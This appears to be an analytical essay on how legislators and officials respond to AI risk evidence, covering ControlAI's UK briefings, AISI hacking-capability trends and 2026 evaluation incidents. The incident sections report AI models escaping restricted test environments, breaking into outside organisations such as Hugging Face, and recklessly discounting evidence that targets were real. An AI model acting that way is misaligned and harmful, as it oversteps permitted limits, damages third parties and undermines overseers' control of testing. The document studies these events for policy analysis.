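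The emails were about AI's economic and ethical effects, and clicks don't measure what legislators came to believe. The fullest record of legislators' beliefs and actions on advanced AI comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its staff have been briefing members of the UK's parliaments since late 2024.

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) is the group's own account of its briefings. Of the more than 70 parliamentarians García Martínez had briefed by May 2025, 80% to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. Many welcomed the chance to ask basic questions. Members of the House of Commons typically have three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems. García Martínez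 considers this lack of capacity the main obstacle.

About one in three agreed to support a public statement that cites experts' warnings about extinction, says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Staff and politicians had told the group that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) reports that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, after 140 first briefings.

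These figures fit the attention account, but they can't establish it. ControlAI had no comparison group, and everyone it briefed had accepted an invitation to hear about the dangers of AI. Nobody recorded what the parliamentarians believed beforehand. García Martínez also acknowledges that AI's harms, such as sexualised deepfakes, became harder to ignore during the same period. A politician may sign because she has changed her mind, because she was already worried, or because she has little to lose by signing.

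The way support grew suggests that information wasn't the only factor. The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get, partly because signing seemed riskier when nobody else had done it. Once 40 or 50 parliamentarians had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues, and getting signatures became easier. If parliamentarians had lacked only the facts, the number of earlier signatures shouldn't have mattered much. But ControlAI's staff had also improved their explanation by then, and a respected colleague's signature is also a reason to take a claim seriously.

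lgonza (2026) and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They count 125 signatures by May 2026, from over 160 meetings and with about three staff working on the UK parliaments. Nearly half of the politicians who hadn't supported the campaign before a meeting went on to sign. The post ranks ControlAI at or near the top for speed. It says less about whether the briefings changed anyone's beliefs.

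The authors disclose that they belong to a group founded by some of ControlAI's staff, and they recommend giving ControlAI more money. Their ranking also depends on which legislators they count. A campaign for a referendum on EU membership signed up 87 members of the House of Commons in about a year. ControlAI's total includes members of the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and only around 46 of its supporters sat in the Commons after sixteen months. The referendum campaign had better connections and a much more familiar cause, though.

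Support in Parliament has led to debates and, in March 2026, to a proposed amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered the amendment when lgonza wrote. Most of the people ControlAI briefed don't control government policy. According to official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

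One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what to do, since going home "very aware" would not help. Another was confident that a company's board would stop it from building a dangerous system, saying "That is what boards are for!" Someone who believes that will see little need to act, even with an accurate view of AI's capabilities.

### From funding decisions to a disputed trend

Inattention is clearly part of why officials respond weakly to evidence. Changing the layout of a page made federal employees more sensitive to a programme's impact, and a 45-minute talk changed tax policy in some Brazilian towns. According to the table of each explanation's predictions, neither would have happened if officials had only been resisting the conclusion or had lacked the power to act on it. But nobody in either experiment had much to lose by accepting the evidence, and the decisions were hypothetical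 or cheap.

A better briefing would probably have less effect on decisions about AI than it did in these cases. Toma and Bell told employees to assume that each programme would work exactly as described, but nobody can say with that confidence what AI will do in three years. A decision aid can calculate the expected loss from a director's own estimate of the risk, but two directors with very different estimates will still disagree about whether a precaution is worth its cost.

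Lee gave policymakers settled findings, but a minister who asks experts about AI gets several incompatible answers. If she discounts much of what they say, she may be responding sensibly to their disagreement or just favoring the expert she likes best. Shortening each expert's report would not show which of these she is doing.

These experiments also mostly gave people one set of facts on one occasion, whereas a trend has to be followed over time. A board could easily put last year's AI results next to this year's, and the side-by-side experiment gives some reason to expect that to help. But directors, like the federal employees, might see which results were better and still misjudge the size of the difference.

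ControlAI, or a group with no position on AI policy, could test briefings in a randomized trial at little extra cost. It could invite parliamentarians as usual, then randomly assign those who accept to be briefed either now or in three months. Before the second group's briefing, everyone in both groups would privately forecast what AI will be able to do and say whether they support regulation. With 140 parliamentarians, 70 in each group, the trial could detect a difference between the groups of about 0.48 standard deviations. Asking parliamentarians who else would need to agree before they could act would help explain why some changed their forecasts but did nothing.

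## Whether sudden incidents move decision makers more than trends

García Martínez couldn't tell how much ControlAI's briefings of British parliamentarians had achieved, because AI's harms were becoming harder to ignore at the same time. It is also hard to tell what moved Washington in 2026. Between July and September, leading AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Senators then demanded answers, arranged briefings and worked on bills. The disclosures may have prompted senators to act when years of rising test scores had not, but they can't explain the US government's most forceful action, which came in June, before any company had disclosed an incident.

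### What officials could have known by June

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for the British government. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

AISI also estimates the length of hacking task, in experts' working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says its estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. That raises the implied growth over a year from about 2.8 times to about 5.9 times. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study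 by Lyptus Research put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. Even forecasters who followed AI closely had guessed too low on Cybench, the hacking test.

UK AISI tested models on self-contained tasks and small simulated networks with no defenders, and warned that the results didn't show how well models would do against defended, real-world systems.

Some US officials had seen results from the government's own tests. Since 2024, a centre in the Commerce Department had been testing Anthropic and OpenAI models before their release, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes creating a new regulator.

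### The events of 2026

| Date | Evidence about AI | Official action |
|---|---|---|
| February | AISI's estimated doubling time falls to 4.7 months | |
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos and limits access to it | A House subcommittee discusses AI's dangers |
| 21 May | | President Trump drops a planned executive order |
| 2 June | | He signs a very similar order |
| 12 June | A report that users could get round a model's safeguards | Export controls force Anthropic to withdraw two models until 1 July |
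| 26 June | | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses an incident | |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents | |
| Early August | AISI reports an incident in its own tests | The White House completes its testing framework |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident | |
| Mid-September | Google confirms that its model entered three companies' systems | Senators write letters, plan a briefing and negotiate a bill |
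| Early December | | Three major federal proposals exist, but none is law |

The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asked developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before releasing them to other partners, and ruled out any compulsory licence. The order followed months of reported argument within the administration about cybersecurity, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, so some officials were evidently thinking about the trend well before July.

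Mythos seems to have made that argument urgent. Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that it partly inspired the draft that Trump dropped in May. A new model only continues a trend, but Anthropic made this one news by calling it too dangerous for public release. Officials may have responded to the trend only once it made headlines, rather than gradually or after an accident.

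The delay in May looks more like institutional friction than a change in anyone's view of how fast AI was improving. Trump rejected the draft hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR, a lobbying firm, describes the order he signed twelve days later as scaled back. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft leaked in May.

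On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, it acted without any formal testing or agreed threshold, apparently because of a report from Amazon about one model's safeguards. Amazon's report therefore seems to have had more influence on the department than two years of results from its own testing centre, although those results may have made officials more willing to believe the report. The administration was also in a long dispute with Anthropic, and Transformer says it is hard to tell whether safety was the real motive.

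Other governments also acted before July. Germany decided on 8 June to set up its own AI security institute, carrying out a commitment from 2024, according to LawAI (2026). New York and California were already passing laws on the most advanced models, and a bipartisan draft of a federal law was circulating in June, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Some action after July had earlier causes too. The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the testing framework, so it was due on 1 August, and the administration reportedly finished it early that month. The framework was therefore not a response to the July disclosures. Several senators then wrote to the administration to ask what it contained, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The White House had still not published the framework in September, as CBS News'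 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports.

### What the incidents added to the trend

If officials learned something new from the incidents, a large reaction could simply reflect the new evidence. Otherwise, they probably reacted because the incidents were *salient*, meaning vivid and hard to ignore.

Suppose two officials are judging whether today's models can break into real companies without human help. One has read AISI's figures and thinks it 80% likely, while the other hasn't and thinks it 20% likely. Both think a credible report of such a break-in would have a 60% chance of appearing this summer if models can do this, and a 5% chance if they can't. The report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 12. If it appears, the first official's estimate rises from 80% to 98% and the second's from 20% to 75%. Both give the report the same weight, but the second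 official's estimate changes far more because it started lower.

The incidents supplied some of the evidence that AISI's tests lacked. OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models. Before it knew who was responsible, Hugging Face called the attack "different from anything we had handled before", according to Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its incidents revealed less about ability because its models relied on basic techniques.

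The incidents revealed more about how models behave. A capability score measures whether a model can break into a system, but not whether it will stop when it finds that the system belongs to a real company. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet.

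By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its pre-release audits hadn't indicated problems this severe. It also reported that it had seen milder forms of the same behaviour earlier and described them in the documents it publishes with new models. So someone who had read those documents closely already knew the problem existed, but the incidents showed how serious it could become.

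An official who knew all about the capability trend could therefore reasonably react strongly to an incident. If she and her colleague both began with a 20% estimate that a model would attack a real system when a test went wrong, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 12 should raise both estimates to 75%.

The number of incidents is a poor guide to how much they should have changed anyone's mind. Anthropic's first review found that six of 141,006 test runs, about one in 23,500, reached outside systems. But when Anthropic recreated a misconfigured test whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic cautions that these recreations may not predict what models would do in the real world.

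Several of the disclosed incidents also shared one cause. One testing company, Irregular, built the tests behind all of Anthropic's incidents and Google's, according to Anthropic and to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Mistakes in the set-up left internet access open and gave a fictional target the same name as a real website. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that when Google confirmed its incidents, it was one of the last leading developers without such a disclosure. A senator could have taken these disclosures as a wave of independent failures. In the incident that AISI reported, however, its testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

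Even Anthropic, which had excellent data, responded to an incident. It regularly measures its models' hacking ability and had records of its own incidents, the earliest from January, but it began searching those records only after OpenAI's disclosure. The disclosure gave it a good reason to check whether its test environments were sealed, which capability scores could not show. Anthropic could still have checked sooner, and it attributes the delay partly to too little monitoring.

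### What Congress was reacting to

Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and planned an investigation, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a closed-door briefing for members of both parties. The speakers included the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton and a researcher who had helped investigate the attack. Both senators were clearly responding to the incidents, at least in part.

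By contrast, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating the most promising bill mainly because an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning about human extinction, according to unnamed sources whom LaCasse cites. Giving up a job at a leading AI company is some evidence that he meant what he said. But AI scientists had signed a public warning about extinction in 2023, so the senators could have heard the main point years earlier. If the sources are right, the bill is better evidence than the incidents are that salience influences decision makers.

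Members of Congress might have turned their attention to AI that autumn even without the break-in. OpenAI was itself lobbying for compulsory national safety rules, and midterm elections were about two months away. Representative Bill Foster said voters consistently raised AI with him as one of their top issues.

Some lawmakers had been worried for months. At the subcommittee's discussion in April, Representative Eli Crane asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, reports that Representative Maxwell Frost said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible safeguards. Frost didn't need an incident to convince him that AI was dangerous, so a sudden change of belief will be a poor explanation if he votes for a safety law in 2027.

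### Why a burst of action fits every explanation

The burst of activity after an incident doesn't help in choosing between these explanations, because each of them could produce it. If the cause is costly attention, an incident is easier to follow than a chart and raises the apparent stakes, so people who had ignored AI take notice. If it is motivated reasoning, an incident makes the evidence harder to explain away, as the Partygate video did. If it is institutional friction, an incident can push pressure that has built up for years past the point where a legislature acts, as in the threshold example. Officials who were sensibly waiting for a warning would act once they received one. And an event that either happens or doesn't can make people see a sudden change in a steady rise, as the lake records did.

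Records from before July would help more. If an official's emails from the spring don't mention hacking by AI, although AISI's figures were in her briefing papers, she probably wasn't paying attention. If she read the figures and looked for reasons to dismiss them, it is more likely that she had a motive for doing so, though she may just have distrusted the tests. If she accepted them and complained that she lacked the votes, the incident must have worked by changing other people's minds or incentives.

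Researchers could also compare officials who had seen the trend data with officials who hadn't. After an incident, the informed officials should revise their estimates of AI's abilities less. Their views about how models behave could still change a great deal, so a survey would have to ask about abilities and behavior separately. If informed officials barely change either estimate but become much keener to act, new information can't be the reason. Asking them whether they would have acted before the incident if the decision had been theirs alone would help separate salience from friction.

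Random assignment would give a fairer comparison than using staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre as the informed group, because people who choose that job probably worried about AI already. If an incident happened between the two rounds of briefings in the randomised trial that ControlAI could run, the researchers could compare how briefed and unbriefed people reacted to the same news. They could then question both groups again a year later. A belief based on new information should outlast the news coverage, while a reaction to the incident's salience would probably fade with it.

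### Whether to wait for a shock

Many advocates expect a crisis to make their proposals politically possible. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that relying on this is a large risk. Damage may arrive too gradually to cause a shock, as when firms hire slightly fewer people each year. Near-misses seldom make national news, and people may not recognise that AI caused a disaster until long after public interest has passed. The first shock may also concern a minor problem, leading parties to take positions that later, more relevant events can't easily change. Leicht compares this to France before the Second World War, which recognised the threat from Germany but built fortifications that the German army went around.

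The events of 2026 support some of this. The incidents made news around the world even though they did limited damage, and Google reported no damage at the three companies its model entered. That counts against Leicht's point about near-misses, although these were actual break-ins. He seems right that people can easily miss a warning. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed its models in their systems. The January incident stayed hidden until August, so officials who were waiting for a warning went months without knowing of the first one. Outsiders learned of it because Anthropic chose to look and to tell them.

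Leicht also doubts that attention produces good policy. In *Seductive Salience*, he argues that once an AI issue becomes prominent, politicians attach it to causes they already have. Sanders, for instance, treats AI as an example of corporate power, and Hawley uses it to argue against big technology companies. Policy then follows the public mood about those causes, and detailed rules suffer. Leicht would prefer that experts and industry quietly settle technical questions such as safety testing before voters take much interest.

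But policy can also change abruptly when the public is barely involved. Ten days after ruling out compulsory licensing, the Trump administration forced two models off the market, and it later decided when OpenAI could release another. The Center for American Progress, which opposes the administration, calls the result a licensing system created in near-total secrecy. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation, according to PYMNTS. He said officials had dismissed the risks and so had hired none of the experts they now needed.

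The usual reply to Leicht is that quiet persuasion fails when companies can spend heavily to prevent regulation, so advocates need public pressure. He accepts that this view is rational for advocates, and that some measures, such as large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs, will never pass without public attention. Events in the autumn give the reply some support. Two Republican senators, one of them the majority leader, were negotiating a safety bill with a Democrat while OpenAI was asking for compulsory rules, a combination that years of briefings and test results had not produced.

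It hadn't produced a law by early December either. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer that month, lists three major proposals, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. If another incident gives one of them enough votes to pass, Congress will probably have little time to rewrite it, so the law's content will depend largely on what its sponsors have already written.
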